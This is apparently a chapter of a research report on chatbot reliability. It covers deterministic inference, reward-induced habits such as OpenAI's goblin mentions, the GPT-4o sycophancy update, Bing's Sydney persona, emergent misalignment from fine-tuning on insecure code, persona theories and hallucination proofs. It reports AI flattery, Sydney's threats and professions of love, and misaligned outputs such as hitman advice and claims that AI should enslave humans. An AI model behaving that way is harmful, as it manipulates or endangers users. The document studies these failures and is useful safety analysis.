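The researchers then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch. One of these parts combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text. With 1,000 tokens and four cores, the usual method gives each core 250 tokens, and a different number of cores would mean different pieces and a different order of addition. The new code always cuts pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, however many cores are free. Engineers call code like this "batch-invariant" because a request gets the same result in a batch of any size. With the new code,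 all 1,000 answers were identical.

The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one chip. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62 percent longer than the standard. The researchers had not put much effort into making the batch-invariant software fast.

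### The price of repeatable answers

Other engineers soon reduced the slowdown. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

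The slowdown can be much larger on big models. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another open-source serving program, on models spread over four chips. Each token took about 1.6 to 10 times as long as in normal operation. Their own method, which keeps the fast code and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and the highest were measured on servers receiving requests faster than they could answer them. Still, a small slowdown is plausible, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant code into its V4 model and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

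An operator can also limit the extra computation to answers that need to be repeatable. In *LLM-42*, also from 2026, the server generates tokens in the usual fast way, recalculates them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to rewrite any that don't match. The extra computation grows with the share of requests that require repeatable answers.

Repeatable answers also help developers, who can find a bug more easily if the same request always reproduces it. Rounding can disrupt training too, because the program that generates a model's practice answers and the program that learns from them may calculate slightly different probabilities. In one training run by Xin and colleagues, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary arithmetic, while a run in which the two programs matched exactly stayed stable and reached 0.843.

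In 2026, anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can turn on a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents one, still in beta, that works on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and lists dozens of tested models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes another, also off by default, that makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero by fixing the seed.

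Customers of commercial services get weaker assurances. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* (2023) offered only a "best effort" and outputs that would "mostly be identical". A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, suggests that the parameter is being phased out. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported system configuration match. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, also describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, says that Anthropic's newer models don't let customers choose temperature zero, and that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore both the temperature and top-p settings.

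### Repeatable, predictable and correct

Variation between identical requests is a trade-off. Engineers know what causes it, have removed it in working systems, and can measure what is lost by removing it. Rounding does not make it inevitable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same operation on an Apple computer and got results that matched to the last bit whatever the batch size. They call batch invariance "an implementation choice". A chatbot that searches the web or remembers past conversations needs more than fixed arithmetic to repeat its answers, because web pages can change even when the seed is fixed. An operator would have to save everything the model received and replay it, which is laborious but possible.

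However, a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B under light, medium and heavy load. In SGLang's normal mode, the load changed the text of the answer to 790 problems but the final result on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. In the deterministic mode, the answers did not change, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong every time, for an accuracy of 93.6 percent. Answers can also vary without being wrong, as with the 80 versions of the answer about Feynman, which all gave his correct date of birth.

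Training a model to give more repeatable answers can make it less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model to favour its own leading token more strongly, whether or not that token was right. The share of its answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but its accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with larger drops when this training was stronger.

Faghih and colleagues paraphrased questions with sampling switched off and found that repeatable answers are not necessarily predictable. Even an identical message may get a different answer after the operator changes the equipment. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model over a different number of chips can change its output, and that batch-invariant code alone does not prevent this.

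Some researchers think determinism is the wrong goal. The subtitle of *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills". They have a point, because variation carries information. If a chatbot gives two different years when a user asks the same question twice, the user learns that the answer is uncertain. A deterministic system would give the same year every time, and the user might take the repetition for confirmation. Yuan and colleagues also advise people who test models to average over many random runs if they can. But developers can have both variety and repeatability, because a system with fixed arithmetic and adjustable seeds can give ten different answers today and the same ten tomorrow. Users still have to check an answer against something other than the same chatbot to know whether it is right.

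## Habits and personas acquired in training

Fixing the random seed and the order of every addition makes a chatbot's answers repeatable, but it doesn't remove the chatbot's bad habits. These habits are stored in the numbers that training adjusted, so they persist on any chip and at any sampling temperature.

Developers train many habits on purpose, such as a polite tone. Others arise because training reinforces any behaviour that happens to go with a good score. CSET describes a program for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays that learned to rely on each hospital's watermark instead of the patient's anatomy. The watermark predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so relying on it scored well. Chatbots can acquire much stranger habits in the same way, because their trainers reward qualities as loosely defined as playfulness and helpfulness.

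### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. When a word is rare, a large percentage rise can mean few extra mentions (a rise from 4 to 11 per million replies, for example, is 175 percent), and the company did not find the level alarming.

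The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities. However, Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained some of the difference.

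OpenAI therefore examined the model's training, using Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, one would expect about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2 percent is 21. With 21 independent datasets, chance would favour the creature words in 16 or more only about 1.3 percent of the time.

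The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. To use invented figures, if goblins went from 1 in 100 replies to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might go from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. This can happen because the model uses largely the same internal numbers whatever the system prompt. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can therefore make it more likely after others, and reinforcement learning does not prevent this.

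OpenAI attributes the habit's growth to a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often in its practice answers. Some of these answers later became material for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which the model learns to imitate examples. The model learned to imitate everything in an example, including parts that hadn't earned the reward, so it became even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

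The evidence that this reward amplified the habit is strong, but the evidence on where the habit began is weaker, because OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 and does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. A direct test would be to train the same model again without the reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

The company's remedies acted on different parts of the loop. In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions dropped. This would have removed about two thirds of them if everyone who had chosen Nerdy then got replies like other users'. Retiring the personality did not change the model, however. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

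OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These measures address the cause and should help later models, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found it. A filter also catches only the words somebody has thought of, and it can remove good examples along with bad ones, as the frog examples show.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins. Such an instruction is easy to add and takes effect immediately, but it does not remove the model's underlying habit. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

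### The update that flattered its users

A more serious habit appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each practice answer on several signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes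 that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
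|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each move 0.2 of the weight to user feedback would both pass if tested separately, because the frank answer still scores higher. With both in place, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to favour it.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the new version with the old one among a small number of users, and those given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers'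 unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become a reward in training. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, it will get more thumbs-up ratings. The testers' unease came from reading the answers, so it was separate evidence and deserved more weight than it got.

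OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy arrived with the update, so the update almost certainly caused it. But the company withdrew the whole update, so the rollback does not show which part was responsible. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later it gave the longer account of several interacting changes, which it called an "early assessment". It had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

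OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the metrics are good. The second promise matters more for unexpected habits, because a test for sycophancy will not detect other habits. But it depends on staff being willing to delay a release because something feels wrong, which they declined to do in April.

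### Three explanations of Sydney

Habits can also combine into what looks like a whole character. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was "not happily married". It insulted and threatened other users.

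Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke it into an unintended tone. The company thought the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes mirrored the tone of the person writing to it. In Roose's account, republished by NZ Herald, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, also pointed to the length and range of the conversation, but said he didn't know why Bing had declared its love.

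If long conversations were the cause, short ones should be safe, and a limit on length should end the trouble. Microsoft soon capped the number of exchanges, but it seems to have changed other things too. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that Bing now ended the conversation when anyone asked about its feelings or about Sydney, so the cap alone can't explain any improvement after that. Length also explains only part of what people saw, since a model that has lost track of the conversation might repeat itself or answer the wrong question, but that does not account for a declaration of love.

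Another explanation is that Microsoft released the model before its post-training was complete. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had urged Microsoft to slow down for this reason. If so, the same model should stay polite in equally long conversations after more training, and early trials should have shown signs of trouble.

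There may have been such signs. Mollman describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after he compared it to a robot called Sofia. When he threatened to report it, it allegedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had tested in India since late 2020, but said the feature used earlier models. Gupta may therefore have been using a different model from Roose's, so his complaint is only weak evidence about how the later one was trained.

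The remaining explanation is that the character came from the models' training text, which contains many stories about machines that resent their makers or fall in love with people. When a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the model may continue it. If so, the strange replies should form a recognisable character, and certain cues, such as the name Sydney, questions about secret rules or a threat, should bring it out even in a short conversation. The similarity between Gupta's and Roose's conversations is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards, because almost any vivid reply will resemble some character in so much text.

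The three explanations are compatible. A long conversation can supply more cues, weak post-training can leave the polite character easy to displace, and the training text can supply the character that replaces it. A researcher could compare the explanations by giving the model a long, dull conversation about tax forms and a short, emotional one, then repeating both after more post-training. If the model lost its polite character in the short conversation but not in the long one, length could not be the main cause.

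### From insecure code to violent advice

In 2023, the case for the persona explanation rested mostly on resemblance. Researchers have since tested it by changing what a model learns and checking whether its whole character changes. The best-known result is called "emergent misalignment", where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers and users want.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer is code with a security hole and no warning or comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of tests. The researchers also asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent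 ones.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included a suggestion that a bored user look for expired medicines that could make them "feel woozy", advice to someone tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and a statement that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

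Three comparisons helped to identify the cause. Training on secure code did not make a model broadly misaligned, so the extra training alone was not responsible. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests did not cause broad misalignment either, although that model did comply with such requests. The insecure-code model usually still refused them, which suggests that it had not simply lost its safety training. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it for a harmless reason. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 report by Betley et al., gives a computer security class as an example. Training on these conversations did not make the model broadly misaligned, so the effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

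Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. In another experiment, the team used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a model on the resulting 14,927 sequences, with the system prompt removed. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on number sequences from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. Other teams have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of exploiting flaws in a scoring system.

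Work that Betley and colleagues cite found that the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, and that further training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced it. A few bad examples in a large collection are therefore unlikely to do this much damage. Betley and colleagues also warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the datasets were at least partly written by other models, and it is less clear how often human-written data has the same effect.

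Researchers have found it difficult to teach a model the narrow task without also causing the broad change. The team tested an open model every 10 steps of training, looking for a point where it had learned to write insecure code but had not yet become misaligned. The skill and the misalignment developed too closely together for stopping early to work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that avoided the problem without making the model learn the task less well.

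Zhang and colleagues made more progress on prediction. A model with emergent misalignment may answer some questions badly and others well. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training, and found they could use it to partly predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers might eventually be able to identify the questions most at risk of misaligned answers before training. This is an early result on a known problem, and developers would still have to know what to look for.

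### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for these results. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting what a person will write next requires some grasp of that person's beliefs and aims. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, which the paper compares to a character in a story that the model is writing.

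On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a careless or malicious person in other ways. Someone who writes the same code because a teacher asked for it is just being helpful. Proponents compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying. Developers can therefore prevent the problem by rewriting the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, a technique called "inoculation prompting".

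A model can also learn a behaviour from text that describes an assistant, without seeing any examples of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no German replies. Stories about AI may have a similar effect. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a "secret goal", and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a well-known example from writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see why Claude's post-training would have rewarded it.

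Other researchers have looked for these characters inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control traits such as sycophancy and making up facts. Researchers can find such a pattern by comparing the model's average activity when it shows the trait with its average activity when it does not. Adding the pattern during a conversation strengthens the trait, and subtracting the pattern weakens the trait. Anthropic gives Grok's outburst of July 2025 as an example of the unexplained changes in character that prompted this work.

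Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment and found a "toxic persona" pattern that was more active than in the original model. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its original training text. Changing the pattern's strength made the misaligned behaviour more or less common, and this effect is much better evidence than resemblance.

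Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much the model behaves like an assistant. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end, and its behaviour became less assistant-like as it moved. The direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Nobody outside Microsoft can now run this test on the Sydney conversations, but the finding shows that at least some models drift in the way the persona explanation requires, and that the drift depends on the kind of conversation as well as its length.

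The theory has weaknesses, some of which Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, reasoned that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said that it was correct. Few human characters behave like that. The researchers suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and any other behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal, little could count against it. The researchers also warn that present tools may be better at finding patterns from the original training text than patterns created in post-training, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour. They are unsure how completely the theory explains chatbots' behaviour.

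A reward for creature words, and a loop that copied those words into later training data, may be enough to explain the goblins without a persona. A persona would explain more if the model had also picked up other nerdy habits in conversations where no one had selected the Nerdy personality. OpenAI reports that the model mentioned other creatures too, but not whether it also began, for example, to bring up philosophy more often.

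### Whether an unintended habit is a bug

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared the company's explanation to a report on a service outage. There is a good case for calling it a bug. OpenAI did not want the behaviour, as its published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The company traced the problem to a particular update and withdrew it within days. In the goblin case, it found the reward responsible and removed it.

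OpenAI found the causes only after users had encountered the behaviour, but that doesn't show that habits are something other than bugs. The causes of many ordinary bugs are also found only after users encounter them, including the one that put Thai characters into Claude's answers.

The goblins came from a mistake in the design of the reward, even though no line of code was wrong. The training algorithm made highly scored answers more likely, as its programmers intended, but people also chose the scores, and the reward favoured goblins when its designers wanted nerdiness. Engineers routinely call it a bug when a program correctly carries out a badly written specification. But a programmer can usually work out what a specification requires by reading it, while nobody could have predicted the goblins from a reward for being playful and wise.

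The strongest reason not to call the habit itself a bug is that retraining only makes it less frequent. By contrast, once Anthropic corrected the code that dropped the most probable token, the code worked as intended. Retraining changes the scores a model gives to tokens, but the formula that turns those scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every answer remains possible. If retraining cut harmful flattery from 1 answer in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a service that gives a million answers a day would still produce about 100 harmfully flattering ones each day. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it only restored the previous model, whose sycophancy its staff had already been discussing as a risk.

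An operator could block the word "goblin" as completely as it could block Thai characters, but the chatbot then couldn't discuss *The Hobbit* properly. Flattery can't be blocked with a list of words, because a phrase like "You're right" is a good answer when the user is right. A filter would have to check whether the user is right.

The word "bug" therefore fits the reward better than the habit, because OpenAI could locate the reward's cause and remove it. Once a model has learned the habit, developers can discourage it by instruction, further training or subtracting a persona vector, but they cannot yet remove it and be sure that nothing else has changed. CSET similarly warns that a fix for misbehaviour in general may not work and may leave the system open to a new kind of attack. When GPT-5.5 reached testers, OpenAI already knew where the goblins came from but still had to instruct the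 model not to mention them.

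## Whether false answers are statistically unavoidable

Several researchers have tried to prove that no amount of retraining will rid chatbots of hallucination, the habit of presenting false statements as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

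Each of these proofs relies on assumptions that a working chatbot doesn't have to meet, and none covers every kind of false answer. Even so, they are the basis for headlines like Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, from April 2024.

### Facts missing from the training text

A model that never rules out any answer will sometimes give a false one, so the useful question is how often it does. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a minimum rate of false answers even for a model trained only on true documents about a world that never changes.

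The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from rules. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has never read about that lunch can't work out what she ate, but it can use the rules of arithmetic to work out that 572 is less than 120,523.

The other main premise is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require that statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with about that same frequency, on average. People constantly write about lunches nobody has mentioned before, so a calibrated model must also describe new lunches. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the far more numerous imaginary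 ones, so nearly all the new lunches it describes never happened.

The rate therefore depends on how much real text concerns facts that the training text left out. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often they come up from the share of training statements that appear exactly once. If one statement is removed at random from the training text, that share is the chance that the remaining text doesn't contain it. A new statement should be unfamiliar about as often. Suppose a collection has ten statements, of which four give Einstein's birthday, four give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of two different people mentioned nowhere else. Two of the ten statements appear only once, so the estimate is 20 percent.

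Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002, and the term before it is tiny when possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under these conditions a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the share of missing facts, so the bound is close to the actual rate.

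If half the lunches in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half the lunches it describes. The theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent book titles, because a real book usually appears in many places. The same is presumably true of most court rulings. Scientific American reports that a judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 over a brief drafted with ChatGPT that cited more than six invented cases.

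Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Vempala told Scientific American that an uncalibrated model may write formulaically and repeat itself.

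The formula is also a poor guide to any particular model's hallucination rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that miscalibration and the share of facts seen once affected hallucination by amounts that varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended this argument to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". They started from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them from error-free text and half picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Any language model can sort the pile if we accept a statement as valid whenever the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|. The researchers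 prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between how often the model's own statements pass the rule and how often real ones do.

The proof covers the two mistakes the rule can make. One is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/|E| of the false half of the pile, and the model produces each accepted one at a rate higher than 1/|E|. The share of the false half that the rule accepts is therefore no larger than the rate at which the model produces those falsehoods.

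The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Statements below the threshold are as common in the model's output as in real text, apart from the gap δ. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's output below the threshold, because there are only |V| of them and the model produces each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the error shares from both halves of the pile gives 2 × err_iiv, which therefore cannot exceed err + |V|/|E| + δ.

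A calibrated model that rarely produces falsehoods must be good at recognising them. It cannot recognise a wrong birthday if the training text never mentioned the right one, because no pattern distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one with no post-training) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

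In the exact theorem for such facts, the minimum error rate is the 20 percent minus 2/364 (about half a percentage point), δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, this minimum is about 8 percent with a million examples, 18 percent with 100 million and 19 percent with 10 billion. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the training text left out. The model can still give Einstein's birthday correctly, because it appears often in the text, and may even have memorised birthdays that appeared only once.

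A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the inequality because δ would be large. If the training text answered 95 percent of birthday questions with a date, δ would be 0.95 and the lower bound on the error rate would fall below zero. Pretraining pushes the model away from this solution because, when the model puts too much or too little probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities together lowers the loss. The training algorithm therefore tends to make δ small.

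For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have limited use as a chatbot.

Some errors on simple questions have a different cause. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the question contained the answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one D. A better model can eliminate such errors. In the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish one-off details, where pretraining makes errors unavoidable, from recurring regularities such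 as grammar, where it does not.

### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers this way. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

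OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly better if only right answers count, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones. The table shows that a model can give far fewer wrong answers with little loss of right ones, but it doesn't prove that marking causes hallucination. Training two otherwise identical models under different marking rules could test that. The 2025 paper instead relies on reasoning about incentives and a survey of tests.

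### A proof that covers every computable model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on calibration. They assume that a language model is a program that always produces some output, that every question has exactly one correct answer, and that the correct answers may follow any rule a program could compute. They conclude that, for any list of models a program could generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model is wrong at least once.

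The proof uses the diagonal argument of the mathematician Georg Cantor. One writes the models' answers in a table, then chooses correct answers that disagree with the entries on the diagonal. In an invented example with three models:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | No | No | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

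Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The correct answer to question 10, for example, differs from the answers of the first ten models. The tenth model is therefore wrong on question 10 and every later question.

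The argument's weakness is that it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers, whereas the chemical symbol for gold does not depend on what any chatbot replies. The theorem shows that no model would be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't identify a question that a given chatbot will get wrong in the actual one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that it presumes a truth defined outside the set of models.

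Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the argument is too broad to explain why specific false answers occur. He added that models hallucinate even on simple requests, which a theorem about problems beyond a model's abilities doesn't explain. This objection seems right, because R1 counted the Ds correctly even though it is as much a computable model as DeepSeek-V3.

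The theorem is more relevant to tasks that are too hard for any chatbot. One example from Xu and colleagues is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings, which no chatbot could write out. There is no general method for answering some other questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But in both cases the chatbot could decline to answer.

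Infinitely many errors may also matter very little if the messages that cause them are rare. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version of Xu's theorem. They also prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. Both results can hold at once. For example, a chatbot that went wrong only on messages longer than a million characters, and on all of them, would make infinitely many errors. But if one message in a billion were that long, only one answer in a billion would be wrong.

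The result from Suzuki and colleagues assumes some knowledge of how long messages tend to be, and the data it requires could be far more than anyone has, so it does not imply that hallucinations will disappear. It does mean that the diagonal argument cannot explain why today's chatbots err as often as they do. They attribute practical failures to the data and the algorithms instead.

### Answering only when confident

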